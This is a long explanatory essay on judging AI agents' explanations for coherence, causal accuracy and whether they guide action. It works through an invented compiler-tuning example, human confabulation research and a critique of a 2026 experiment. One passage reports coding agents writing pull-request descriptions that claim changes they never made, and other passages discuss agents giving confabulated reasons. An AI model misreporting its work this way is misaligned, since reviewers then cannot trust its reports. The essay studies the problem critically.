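# Whether an AI agent's explanation is coherent, accurate about causes, and a guide to its actions

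## An agent's explanation and the three questions to ask of it

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. An AI agent is a language model that can also act. It observes a situation, chooses an action, sees the result and continues, often for many steps. The model that chooses the actions also writes prose, so an agent can give reasons for what it does. It may write that a software change will work because it removes a bottleneck, or that it picked one tool over another because of an error message. A reader can ask whether such an explanation's parts fit together, whether it is right about causes, and whether the agent acted because of it. Whether the action worked is a separate question.

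### Where an agent explains itself

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program surrounding the model combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a command, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a message instead of a tool request.

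An agent may give explanations at several points in the cycle. Before a tool call, the model may write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. Users mostly see a summary of it, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Codex also has a planning tool with an optional "explanation" field, and the closing message often contains reasons too. When a coding agent offers its work to a shared project, it submits a pull request, which is a proposed change for the project's maintainers to review, and writes a description of it. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) calls these descriptions the primary channel between agents and human reviewers. A description can misstate the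 changes themselves, not just the reasons for them. In 406 of the 23,247 agent-written pull requests analysed (1.7%), the description was badly at odds with the code, most often because it claimed changes that the agent had not made.

Agents often give reasons in these descriptions but little evidence for them. *Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,343 pull requests in which agents set out to make software faster or lighter. About 86% named a mechanism, such as storing a result for reuse or reading a file once instead of many times, but 57% supported the claim with only reasoning or nothing. People are not much more careful than agents. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,130 performance changes by agents with 1,130 by humans. Among the changes that came with any evidence,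 only about half in each group reported a performance figure.

### A running example

An invented case makes the questions easier to handle. A user asks an agent to speed up a program that multiplies two large grids of numbers. The program is in the language C, and a compiler, GCC, turns it into machine instructions. The agent measures the program and writes:

> The inner loop jumps around in memory, so most of its reads miss the cache. Turning on loop interchange will cut the cache misses and make the program faster. I am choosing this setting because of the high miss rate.

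It then turns the setting on, compiles the program again and times it. The run time falls from ten seconds to six.

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache. A cache miss occurs when the data to be read is not there and the processor has to wait for the much slower main memory. C stores a grid row by row, so a loop that runs along a row usually finds the next numbers in the block of data the processor has just fetched, while a loop that steps down a column reads from a different row at every step. Loop interchange swaps the order of nested loops so that the innermost one runs along the rows.

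The setting is real. According to GCC's *Options That Control Optimization*, it can improve cache performance and also allow further optimizations such as vectorization, in which one instruction handles several numbers at once. So the four seconds saved have at least two possible causes, and the agent named one of them.

*AutoPass* (2026) describes an agent of this sort that tunes the settings of another compiler, LLVM. Its instructions include the run time and hardware readings from the previous attempt, and a request to "explain the rationale using the observed bottlenecks". In one round, the agent made the compiler restructure loops much more aggressively and said it did so because the compiler had missed opportunities so far.

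### When the agent writes it, and what it is about

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation's timing by whether it comes before, during or after the thing explained. For an agent, the relevant moment is the choice of action. An *advance explanation* is one that the agent writes before it chooses, so the text could influence the choice. A *later explanation* is one that it writes after the action, so the text may correctly report the action's causes but cannot have been one of them.

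Readers can easily misjudge whether an explanation came before or after the action it describes. An agent that must give settings and a rationale in a single reply may write the settings first, in which case the rationale comes too late to have influenced them, even though the compiler has not yet run. A closing message explains work already done, but Codex adds it to the prompt for the next turn, where it can affect what the agent does next. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that prompting a model to explain its decisions may change those decisions, so a user who demands reasons in advance may influence the agent's work as well as observe it.

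The reader also has to settle whether each claim in an explanation is about the world or about the agent. "Loop interchange will cut the cache misses" is about the world, and any engineer with the program and a way of counting misses can check it without involving the agent. "I am choosing this setting because of the high miss rate" is about the agent. Measuring the program doesn't directly test this claim, because the agent might turn on loop interchange for every program that multiplies grids, whatever the miss rate. Agents tend to combine the two kinds of claim in one sentence ("I turned on interchange to fix the cache misses"), and the reader then has to separate them before checking either.

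### What "because" asks for

Both kinds of claim are about causes, and two ideas are enough to say what would make them true. Suppose a lamp will not light, and its owner changes the bulb and also moves the plug to another socket. The lamp comes on, but she still does not know what was wrong. If she had changed only the bulb, she would know whether the old one was the problem. That would have been an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing one factor while holding the others fixed to see what happens. A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if she had left the old bulb in, the lamp would have stayed dark". She cannot observe what would have happened, but she can put the old bulb back and see whether the lamp lights. An intervention like this is usually the best available evidence for a counterfactual.

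Such repeats are easy to do with software. The user in the example can compile the program with and without loop interchange, run both versions on the same machine with the same data, and count the cache misses. To separate the two possible causes of the speed-up, the user can leave interchange on and switch vectorization off. If the misses stay low but the run time returns to ten seconds, fewer misses alone did not make the program faster.

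To test the claim about the agent, the user changes what the agent sees, giving it the same task with a low miss rate in the measurements and everything else unchanged. If the agent proposes loop interchange just as often, the miss rate probably wasn't the cause of its original proposal, unless another reason took its place when the rate was low. The comparison needs more than one run because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, a language model can give different outputs and different explanations for an identical input.

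### The three conditions, and success

The conditions differ in what they relate the explanation to.

- *Coherence* relates the parts of the explanation to one another. Its claims are consistent and its steps follow.
- *Causal accuracy* relates the explanation to the causes it names. Those causes are the real ones, either in the world or in the agent's own decision, and a verdict has to state which.
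- *Action-guidance* relates the explanation to the action. The agent acts as it does because of what the explanation says.

A reader who knows the subject well enough to see whether each step follows can judge coherence from the text. The agent's explanation is coherent because changing the loop order is a sensible remedy if the current order causes reads to miss the cache. It would be incoherent if the agent had written that the loop already runs along the rows and then proposed reordering it to make it run along the rows. Coherence does not depend on whether the premises are true, so the explanation would be coherent even if the miss rate were negligible.

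Causal accuracy about the agent's decision is easy to confuse with action-guidance. Suppose that the high miss rate led the agent to choose the setting, and that the agent wrote nothing until it had finished. Its report is accurate about the decision but could not have guided it, because the report did not exist when the agent chose. To guide an action, an explanation must come before it and make a difference to it, so that if the explanation had given slow disk reads as the cause instead, the agent would have done something else. Even that may not be enough to show that the agent acted because of the explanation. What more "because of" requires is a long-standing problem in philosophy, which calls the relation between an action and the reason for which someone does it *basing*.

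*Success* means that the action achieves its aim, here a faster program with the same results. It relates the action to the goal and does not involve the explanation. Sehgal and colleagues measured success and the stated reason separately for 82 of their pull requests. They timed the code before and after each change and recorded whether activity inside the machine shifted as the stated mechanism would require. Thirty-two changes made the code faster, and the expected signal appeared in 28 of those. Six more changes showed the signal without any gain in speed. In one case, an agent had promised to load a photo library's items on demand instead of all at once. The run time fell from 2.60 to 2.28 seconds, which alone would have seemed to support the agent's explanation, but the program was reading about two and a half times as much data and running 32 threads (parallel strands of work) instead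 of 19. The signals are weaker evidence than this case suggests. Many of the 28 rest on a drop in the number of instructions, which falls with almost any speed-up, so a signal that appears is consistent with the stated reason but does not prove it.

### Where the standard comes from

Chacón Sartori proposed the three-part standard in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (March 2026), after an experiment in which successful action and correct explanation did not always occur together. He asks for coherence; *grounding*, meaning that the explanation predicts the changes people then observe in the world; and basing, meaning that the agent's actions result from its explanations through a reliable connection. He names success separately, as "pragmatic competence". He holds that an agent must meet all three conditions to be credited with understanding, but leaves open whether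 they are enough. Causal accuracy is broader than his grounding because it also covers what the agent claims about its own decision.

Earlier work mostly drew a single contrast, between an explanation's *plausibility*, how convincing it is to people, and its *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg made this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) applied the contrast to the explanations that language models give of themselves and argued that the field had overemphasized plausibility. The contrast is still the usual one. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) builds on it and treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

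Neither plausibility nor faithfulness exactly matches one of the newer conditions. Plausibility depends on the audience, since a diagnosis that convinces a patient may not convince a doctor, whereas coherence is a property of the text. Faithfulness is accuracy about what caused the agent's own decision, and it does not cover other causal claims, such as whether loop interchange reduces cache misses. Neither term covers whether an explanation guides what the agent does, a question that hardly arises for a model that returns one answer and stops.

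### Who needs which answer

Someone who only wants to rely on the action often needs to know only that it worked. If the program is faster, its output is unchanged and it will stay on the same machine, the user can keep the setting and ignore the explanation. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a similar allowance in Quanta Magazine for AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structure, which seems to work although nobody knows what associations it relies on. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason" as a basis for trust. The reason matters once conditions change, for example when the program moves to a machine with a larger cache.

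An engineer who relies on the diagnosis needs it to be accurate about causes in the world. If vectorization produced the six-second run time, that result doesn't justify spending a month rearranging the program's data to avoid cache misses.

A person who has to forecast what the agent will do next, perhaps before letting it run unattended, needs an explanation that is accurate about what caused the agent's decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, in tests on five families of models, a model's explanation of its own answer helped other models predict its behaviour, and helped more than an explanation of the same answer by a model from a different family. An explanation could forecast an agent's choices without guiding them, just as a falling barometer forecasts rain without causing it. But a person who hopes to change what the agent does by correcting its explanation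 needs the explanation to guide the action.

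## Why an answer to one question does not settle the others

An explanation that meets one of the conditions can fail either of the others. The table gives a case for each of the eight combinations of conditions met and failed. In every case, an agent enables loop interchange for a program that multiplies grids. An explanation counts as accurate if everything it says about the program is true. The last column shows where the five profiles from Chacón Sartori's taxonomy of agents fit, with his "grounding" read as accuracy and his "basing" as guidance.

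| Coherent | Accurate | Guiding | Case | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The agent writes that interchange will cut the cache misses, which is true, and turns it on for that reason. | Genuine understanding |
| yes | yes | no | The agent writes the same true account but would have turned interchange on whatever it had written. | Impotent diagnosis |
| yes | no | yes | The agent writes the same account of a program that hardly ever misses the cache, and acts on it. | none |
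| yes | no | no | The agent turns interchange on out of habit, then credits fewer cache misses for a gain that came from vectorization. | Competent confabulation |
| no | yes | yes | The agent writes "The file's name is grid.c, so interchange will cut the cache misses" and acts on it. Interchange does cut them. | none |
| no | yes | no | The agent writes the same remark about the file name after it has chosen the setting. | none |
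| no | no | yes | The agent writes that the loop already runs along the rows and that interchange will make it do so, and acts on the second claim. | Tacit expertise |
| no | no | no | The agent turns interchange on out of habit and adds the same contradictory account afterwards. | Brute success |

The same text can belong in several rows. Suppose an agent says that most reads miss the cache and that loop interchange will reduce the misses. This explanation is coherent on any machine, but it is false on one whose cache can hold both grids. On either machine, the agent may act on the explanation or ignore it. Even a careful rereading therefore can't show whether the explanation is accurate or whether it guided the action.

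### What the five profiles leave out

Three rows have no profile. The most important describes an agent that acts on a coherent but false account. Correcting this agent's account can change what it does next, whereas correcting a competent confabulator's account may change only the wording of its next explanation. Someone who sees only a false explanation and a good result can't tell which of the two agents produced them.

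An action can be based on a wrong explanation and still succeed. A traveller who misreads the timetable may leave home an hour early and, because of heavy traffic, catch a train she would otherwise have missed. So when an agent succeeds despite a wrong explanation, it doesn't follow that its action was not based on the explanation, although Chacón Sartori takes such cases as a sign of this. He also treats correct diagnoses followed by failed remedies as lacking a proper basis, but the diagnosis may still have guided the remedy. A doctor may prescribe an antibiotic because she has correctly diagnosed an infection, and the bacteria may turn out to resist it.

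Part of the problem is that the profile names imply whether the agent succeeded, which none of the three conditions covers. An agent may write a correct diagnosis, ignore it, and still speed up the program out of habit. Under the three conditions, this case counts as "impotent diagnosis", a name that wrongly suggests the agent failed.

"Tacit expertise" has a different problem, which Chacón Sartori illustrates with a master craftsman who knows where to strike the chisel but cannot say why. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a person can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to tell how she keeps her balance. His explanation is that we know some things only by relying on them while we attend to something else. A cyclist, for instance, relies on small sensations of tilt while she watches the road.

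Chacón Sartori credits the craftsman with basing because his actions follow reliably from his experience. But Chacón Sartori defines basing as a connection from an agent's *explanations* to its actions, and the craftsman has no explanation, so the table uses the word in a different sense from the definition. An expert who offers no explanation can't be judged on any of the three conditions and belongs in none of the eight rows. If she offers one when pressed and gets it wrong, she may land in the same row as the competent confabulator, however good her work is. So an agent that explains itself badly may still be very good at the task.

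### False reasons in people

People's explanations can also be coherent without being accurate about causes or guiding action. Neurologists use the word *confabulation* for the fluent, sincere and badly supported accounts that some patients give of themselves. Hirstein (2009), in *Introduction: What is confabulation?*, describes patients in whom surgeons have separated the two halves of the brain. When experimenters flash a command that only the right half receives, the left hand obeys, and the left half produces a made-up reason for the movement. In another case, electrical stimulation of the brain makes a patient's arm move, and she says that she felt like stretching it. Her explanation is coherent, but it is wrong about the cause and did not produce the movement.

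Hirstein says a person confabulates when she confidently claims something she believes, the belief is poorly supported, and she doesn't know that it is, although she should. A confabulation can therefore be true. If a patient with a severe memory disorder names the wrong day four times and then says, correctly, that it is Tuesday, Hirstein would still be inclined to call the answer a confabulation. An explanation can be accurate by luck in the same way, which is a reason not to infer from one accurate explanation that the next will be accurate. Hirstein's definition requires belief, however, and Chacón Sartori claims only that language models may show a "structural analog" of confabulation.

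Some patients act on false beliefs. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2013) describes a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a blood vessel burst in her brain, who was convinced that she worked at the clinic. She repeatedly left her therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. Her belief was false but explained her actions, a combination missing from the five profiles. Patients with this syndrome also justify their actions with apparently invented stories, so the same person may act on one false account and make up another afterwards.

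*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known evidence about healthy people. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passersby looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was the best quality, and explained their choice. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had affected them, virtually everyone denied it. The psychologists had found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

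Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this and other studies that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They argued that people explain a choice by working out a plausible cause for it, much as an onlooker would, and that their explanation is correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. They acknowledged some weaknesses in the evidence, including that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

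Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, raise a more serious objection, which they credit to Smith and Miller (1978). Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair if it is no worse than the one before. Since the pairs are identical, she ends up with the one on the far right. Position affected only the order in which she looked, and she made each decision by judging quality. She is then right to cite quality and to deny that position influenced her choice. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person.

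The shopper is wrong that the right-hand pair of stockings is better. But if Newell and Shanks are right, that belief did guide her choice, so her report that she chose the pair for its quality is true. On Nisbett and Wilson's reading she is confabulating, while on Newell and Shanks's she is another person acting on a coherent but false account. Both readings fit the same choices and answers, so to decide between them an experimenter would have to ask about the comparisons, which Nisbett and Wilson did not do.

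It is also unclear how far the result generalizes. A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review points out that people choosing between identical stockings have no good reason to report, so almost any reason they give will be wrong. This makes the case a poor test of self-knowledge in general. The debate continues in *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), which contends that the case concerns the causes of a decision process, whereas introspection gives access to the process itself.

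Recent evidence is much more favorable to people's self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Other participants saw someone's choices and earned money for inferring the weights accurately, but they were less accurate than the person who had made the choices. That is hard to explain if people can only infer their own reasons from their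 choices, as an observer would.

Individuals' accuracy still ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The participants also knew from the start that they should attend to how they chose, and they reported on attributes they could plainly see, so the studies provide little evidence about influences that nobody thinks to mention. Nisbett and Wilson's general claim now looks too strong. But a person can sincerely give a sensible reason that did not influence what she did, and the split-brain cases support this narrower claim even without the stocking study.

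### Where the conditions depend on one another

The conditions are distinct but not wholly independent. Contradictory claims cannot all be true, so a fully accurate explanation must be consistent, and a reader who finds a contradiction knows without measuring anything that some part of the explanation is false. The table still has two cases that are incoherent and accurate, because coherence also requires the steps to follow from one another. The file is named grid.c and interchange does cut the misses, but the name is no reason to expect that. If coherence meant only consistency, neither case would be possible. If accuracy came in degrees, incoherent but accurate explanations would be easier to find, since an explanation with nine true claims and one that contradicts them is still mostly accurate.

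An explanation can guide an action only if it comes first, so all four guiding cases require an advance explanation. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* recounts an example of explanations that came too late, a 2005 "choice blindness" study by Johansson and colleagues in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the pictures, and people sometimes explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. The merits they described in that face cannot have led them to choose the other. The effect is less general than it first appeared, since *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) finds that many participants are not blind to the swap. Some may notice it without reporting it.

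Accuracy and guidance are most closely tied when an explanation describes the agent's own decision, so the table leaves such claims out. Suppose an agent writes out its reasoning, acts, and then reports that "this reasoning made me do it". If the report is true, in the sense that the agent acted for the reasons it had written, then the reasoning must have guided the action. The report came after the action and could not have guided it, but it describes reasoning that came earlier.

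The statement "I chose this setting because of the high miss rate" can be true even if the agent's written reasoning had no effect on the choice, because the measurement may have led to the choice and the text separately. Written reasoning can also guide a choice even when the agent's account of that choice is false. For example, an agent might act on both its written diagnosis and the user's remark that she likes loop interchange, but state that the miss rate was its only reason.

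Success can depend on accuracy too. The agent in the running example wrote that loop interchange would make the program faster. If that is true, turning the setting on will speed up the program and the action will succeed. A fully accurate explanation can therefore accompany a failed action only if it does not contain a prediction that the action will work. For instance, it might identify what is slowing the program down but leave open whether the remedy will help.

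## An experiment in which successful action and correct explanation came apart

Chacón Sartori drew his three-part standard from an experiment with two optimization jobs. He ran it between late December 2025 and late January 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5, using GPT-5.2 as a check. He was challenging the assumption that an agent probably understands why something works if it can explain it coherently. He recorded how often the agent's actions worked and how often its hypotheses matched the later measurements. The actions did better than the hypotheses in one job and worse in the other.

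### The loop and the two jobs

Each run lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model received measurements, wrote a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose an intervention from a fixed list, and received the results. It had to spell out its reasoning in a structured format. Chacón Sartori set the model to always pick its most likely continuation, to keep random variation out of its replies. The model wrote its hypothesis before choosing an intervention, so the explanation could have guided the choice.

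In the compiler job, the agent tried to speed up ten small numerical programs from the PolyBench collection, which the compiler Clang was already optimizing at a standard level. It saw three hardware readings: how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle, how often reads missed the first-level (L1) cache, and how often the processor wrongly guessed which way the program would branch. It could choose among 12 compiler hints for vectorizing code, fetching data early, or restructuring loops in one of two ways. Chacón Sartori repeated each configuration 20 times, for more than 4,000 program runs across all strategies.

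In the training job, the agent changed the settings of a small neural network, with about 530,000 adjustable numbers, that was learning to sort photographs into categories. The agent saw the network's loss, a measure of its error, on the training images and on separate validation images. It also saw the size of the gradients, which the training program uses to adjust the network's numbers. The agent could choose from 24 interventions, such as halving the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) or switching to another training method. The network's accuracy started at 78.6%, and the best the agent achieved was 82.4%.

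Chacón Sartori chose these jobs because physical or numerical facts settle the outcome, so nobody has to interpret whether a program ran faster. He also wanted them to differ in *observability*, meaning how directly the measurements reveal the causes at work. Hardware counters give totals but do not show how the processor scheduled its instructions or which data it fetched early. In training, by contrast, a learning rate that is too high soon makes the loss climb. He calls the distance between the observable signals and the true causes the Observability Gap, and he considers it large for the compiler and small for training.

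### The two measures and the results

The *action success rate* is the share of interventions that improved the outcome, whether or not the hypothesis was right. The *abductive success rate*, called the match rate here, is the share of hypotheses that matched the observed changes. For example, if the agent wrote that a lower learning rate would stabilize training and the measures of stability then improved, the hypothesis counted as a match. Chacón Sartori uses the match rate to measure grounding.

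In the compiler job, 72% of actions succeeded and 41% of hypotheses matched, a gap of +31 percentage points. In training, 60% of actions succeeded and 90% of hypotheses matched, a gap of −30 points. The two gaps differ by 61 points. Chacón Sartori calculated a 95% interval of 33 to 91 points for this difference using a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing data.

He illustrates each pattern with one case. On jacobi-2d, a program that repeatedly updates each cell of a grid from its neighbours, the agent proposed to "reduce cache misses via vectorization". The program sped up by at most 1.27%, but the L1 miss rate stayed between about 22.17% and 22.18% through all ten rounds. He concludes that something unmeasured made the program faster, perhaps better fetching of data or more instructions running in parallel.

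In the training case, which comes from the third round, the agent correctly said that switching to another training method, stochastic gradient descent, had made training unstable. The gradients had spiked and the loss had become more variable, which was consistent with that diagnosis. The agent then turned on gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradients, but the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

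### His account of the difference

Chacón Sartori explains the reversal with a model he calls the Epistemic Triangle. Its three corners are the signals the agent observes, the priors it learned in training, and its general knowledge of the domain. The priors are rules of thumb, such as "nested loops with small bodies benefit from unrolling". Domain knowledge lets the agent connect signals and priors in a plausible explanation.

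He thinks the agent relies mostly on its priors when the signals are weak, as with the compiler. It recommends what usually works and gives the usual explanation. The recommendation often succeeds because the rule of thumb is good, but the explanation is often wrong because the agent cannot see the mechanism. When the signals are strong, the agent relies mostly on them and its diagnosis improves. Choosing a remedy is still hard because training settings interact in complicated ways and the rules of thumb for them are less reliable.

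This account fits poorly with another of his conclusions, that the compiler successes were luck. If the agent's priors contain sound rules, its successes are no luckier than those of a cook who salts the pasta water because everyone does. She may be wrong about what the salt does, but the dish will reliably taste better. Likewise, the agent can explain the mechanism poorly and still use a method that works reliably under familiar conditions.

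The model makes three predictions:

- Domains of intermediate observability, such as tuning database queries, should have gaps between +31 and −30 points.
- Among domains with weak signals, those where the agent has weaker priors should show smaller positive gaps.
- Among domains with strong signals, those with simpler sets of possible actions should show smaller negative gaps.

The last two would be more informative tests than the first, because the range in the first is so wide that many domains could fall inside it for unrelated reasons.

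Chacón Sartori notes that the two jobs also differ in ways other than observability, including the number of available actions, the strength of the agent's priors and the complexity of the domain. He acknowledges that he did not vary observability while holding these fixed, so he claims only that it is associated with the reversal, not that it causes it. He suggests that a better test would be to blur the signals in the training job. If the match rate fell while the task and the list of actions stayed the same, observability would be a much stronger candidate for the cause.

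He does reject one rival explanation, that training is the harder job. He argues that both rates would then have been lower in training, but the match rate was higher. This rules out a single kind of difficulty that lowers both rates, though training problems may still be easy to diagnose and hard to fix, like a common cold, for reasons that have little to do with how many measurements the agent sees.

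One of his side experiments suggests that the mismatch between action and explanation depends on the amount of reasoning as well as on observability. When he let the models reason longer and changed nothing else, what he calls the paradox rate fell from 50% to 20%, although the programs did not get faster. The standard model produced the largest speed-up and had the highest paradox rate. He suspects that longer reasoning makes the models more cautious.

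### How firm the figures are

Chacón Sartori acknowledges two weaknesses in the match rate. A reading may move as predicted for an unrelated reason, and a correct mechanism may have no effect on the chosen readings. He estimates the uncertainty at 10 to 15 points and says the reversal holds despite it. His arithmetic is right, because if the true match rates were 56% for the compiler and 75% for training, the gaps would still be +16 and −15.

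More seriously, the match rate may not measure the same thing in both jobs. For jacobi-2d, the hypothesis predicted, among other things, that cache misses would fall, and later readings contradicted this. In the gradient-clipping case, the hypothesis diagnosed something that had already happened, and the evidence was a spike of the kind shown in the agent's own measurements. Describing a visible spike is much easier than predicting the effect of a change. If many of the training matches were like this one, the 90% partly reflects an easier test.

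In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models a harder test, asking them to predict how proposed changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions captured about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated the large effects. The 82% can't be compared directly with Chacón Sartori's 90%, because this test concerns the final score and not the mechanism. But the result bears on his claim that this type of model lacks the capacity to simulate what an intervention would do, since the best model could predict a good part of the outcome, whatever it was doing internally.

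The action success rate also has problems, because its definition sets no minimum gain and run times vary between runs. A hint with no effect would therefore appear to speed up a program about half the time. Such cases may be common. In *SWE-Opt* (2026), a test of how well models speed up existing software, most of the model-written changes that kept a program correct had no effect on performance distinguishable from noise.

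Chacón Sartori's 20 repetitions help with this. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) criticizes tests that time each program only once and cites a common recommendation of at least 30 runs, so 20 is fairly good. But repetition can't remove a bias that is present in every run. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009), Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues found that seemingly harmless details of a set-up can reverse a conclusion about performance. One is the order in which the parts of a program are joined together, which changes where they sit in memory. *How Not to Measure Computer System Performance*, a summary of their results, reports that this order alone shifted the result for one program by 15%.

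A speed-up of 1.27% is small by comparison. It may still be real, since *AutoPass* reports that no tuning method it tried gained more than 0.9% on PolyBench on a desktop-class processor, although against a more demanding baseline. But the miss rate barely moved in ten rounds, which would also be expected if the hints hardly changed the compiled program. In that case the hints would not have succeeded on jacobi-2d, so it would not be an example of a success with a wrong explanation.

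Another side experiment makes the 72% harder to interpret. Chacón Sartori varied how many earlier rounds the agent could see and again measured its success on the compiler job. Average success was highest with five rounds, at 33%, and fell to 20% with ten. He does not reconcile these figures with the 72%. If the success rate were 33% and the match rate stayed at 41%, the compiler gap would be −8 points, negative like the gap in training. The side experiment may have used different programs or a stricter definition of success, but until someone explains the difference, the size of the positive gap is in doubt.

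The statistics also depend on what counts as one observation. He does not state this, but his significance test suggests that each group had ten observations. The Mann–Whitney test compares every observation in one group with every observation in the other and counts how often the first is larger. He reports a count of 100, the maximum for two groups of ten. The ten compiler observations could be the ten programs. Training involved only one network, so its ten observations may be the ten rounds of a single run, which would fit the rates of 60% and 90%. If so, the training result is much weaker than the test suggests, because successive rounds of one run depend on each other and a different outcome in a single round would have changed a rate by ten percentage points.

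### What the totals cannot show

Chacón Sartori says that success and correct explanation can be inversely related, which is a stronger claim than saying that one can occur without the other. He sometimes says the same of coherence and grounding. Neither inverse relation follows from his data.

He did not measure coherence. He treated it as constant because the reply format "enforces internally consistent reasoning chains". A format can require an agent to give its reasoning, but it can't prevent that reasoning from contradicting itself. Even if every explanation was coherent, coherence could not have correlated with anything else, because it never varied. He also suggests that longer reasoning makes the models more self-consistent, which would mean that coherence did vary.

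We can't tell from the overall rates how often success and match occurred together, but we can set limits if both rates cover the same rounds. In the compiler job, 72% and 41% add up to 113%, so at least 13% of rounds had both, and at most 41% did. In training, between 50% and 60% of rounds had both. The table shows what each extreme would mean for every 100 rounds.

| Job | Rounds with both | Successes when the hypothesis matched | Successes when it did not |
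|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler, least overlap | 13 | 13 of 41 | 59 of 59 |
| Compiler, most overlap | 41 | 41 of 41 | 31 of 59 |
| Training, least overlap | 50 | 50 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| Training, most overlap | 60 | 60 of 90 | 0 of 10 |

A matching hypothesis goes with a much better chance of success in both jobs if the rounds with matching hypotheses overlap as much as possible with the successful rounds, and with a worse chance if they overlap as little as possible. The published rates fit either possibility. Counting the successful rounds that also had a matching hypothesis would show which is right. Averages for each job can't replace that count, just as a country having many umbrellas and many wet people doesn't show that umbrellas fail to keep people dry.

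The same arithmetic supports his more modest claim. Whatever the overlap, at least 31% of compiler rounds had a success without a match, and at least 30% of training rounds had a match without a success. So if the measures are roughly right, a substantial share of rounds had either success or a correct explanation without the other. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), a later paper on scientific agents, similarly concludes that a successful intervention is not by itself evidence of causal understanding.

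### Whether the agent acted on its explanations

Chacón Sartori infers from the mismatches between success and explanation that the agent's actions were not properly based on its explanations. That doesn't follow, as the misread timetable and the failed antibiotic showed. The most important gap is that he did not test whether the explanations influenced the actions.

The jacobi-2d agent may have chosen vectorization because it wrongly believed that this would reduce cache misses. Language models can be misled this way. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model given a plausible but wrong rationale usually chose the action that the rationale supported.

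The gradient-clipping case is some evidence that the agent's explanation guided its action. The agent said that the gradients were unstable, and from 24 possible interventions it chose one that acts directly on the gradients. One would expect that choice if the diagnosis had led to it, but the measurements may instead have prompted both.

Chacón Sartori explains basing with a student who gives the right answer while ignoring the teacher's sound explanation. The example works because readers know that the student ignored the explanation, but in the experiment nobody knows whether the agent ignored its own hypothesis. To find out, a researcher would have to change the hypothesis and see whether the action changed too. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does something similar by inserting a sentence that favors another action into an agent's reasoning and comparing its effect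 with that of a neutral sentence. Chacón Sartori's loop would have suited such a test well, because the agent wrote its hypothesis before choosing an action from a short fixed list.

His second argument does not rely on single failures. He says that if the agent based its outputs on accumulated evidence, they should improve with feedback. But average success fell when the agent could see ten earlier rounds instead of five, so he calls language models "one-shot reasoners" that start afresh from their priors each time. The averages, however, combine large changes in opposite directions. With the longer history, success fell from 50% to 0% on one program and rose from 0% to 40% on another. The argument also concerns whether the agent uses past evidence, not whether it acts on the hypothesis it has just written. An agent could ignore nine rounds of results, form a hypothesis from habit, and still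 act on it.

Other agents have improved with feedback. With *AutoPass*, the average speed-up across 31 programs rose from 1.0% after one round to 4.0% after three, and the number of programs that became slower fell from 13 to 6. Part of this gain comes from keeping the best of three attempts, which would raise the figures even if the agent learned nothing. In one case, however, the agent's first settings slowed down a sorting program and more than doubled its cache misses, and a second agent attributed this to overly aggressive settings and recommended more cautious ones. By the third round, the program ran 2.8% faster than at the start. This one case doesn't establish that the diagnosis caused the improvement, but it is evidence against a general rule that language models can't use feedback.

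He did not measure basing, so his data cannot show, as he says they do, that it is necessary for understanding. It may well be necessary, but the case for that has to come from philosophy and other experiments.

### His replies to objections

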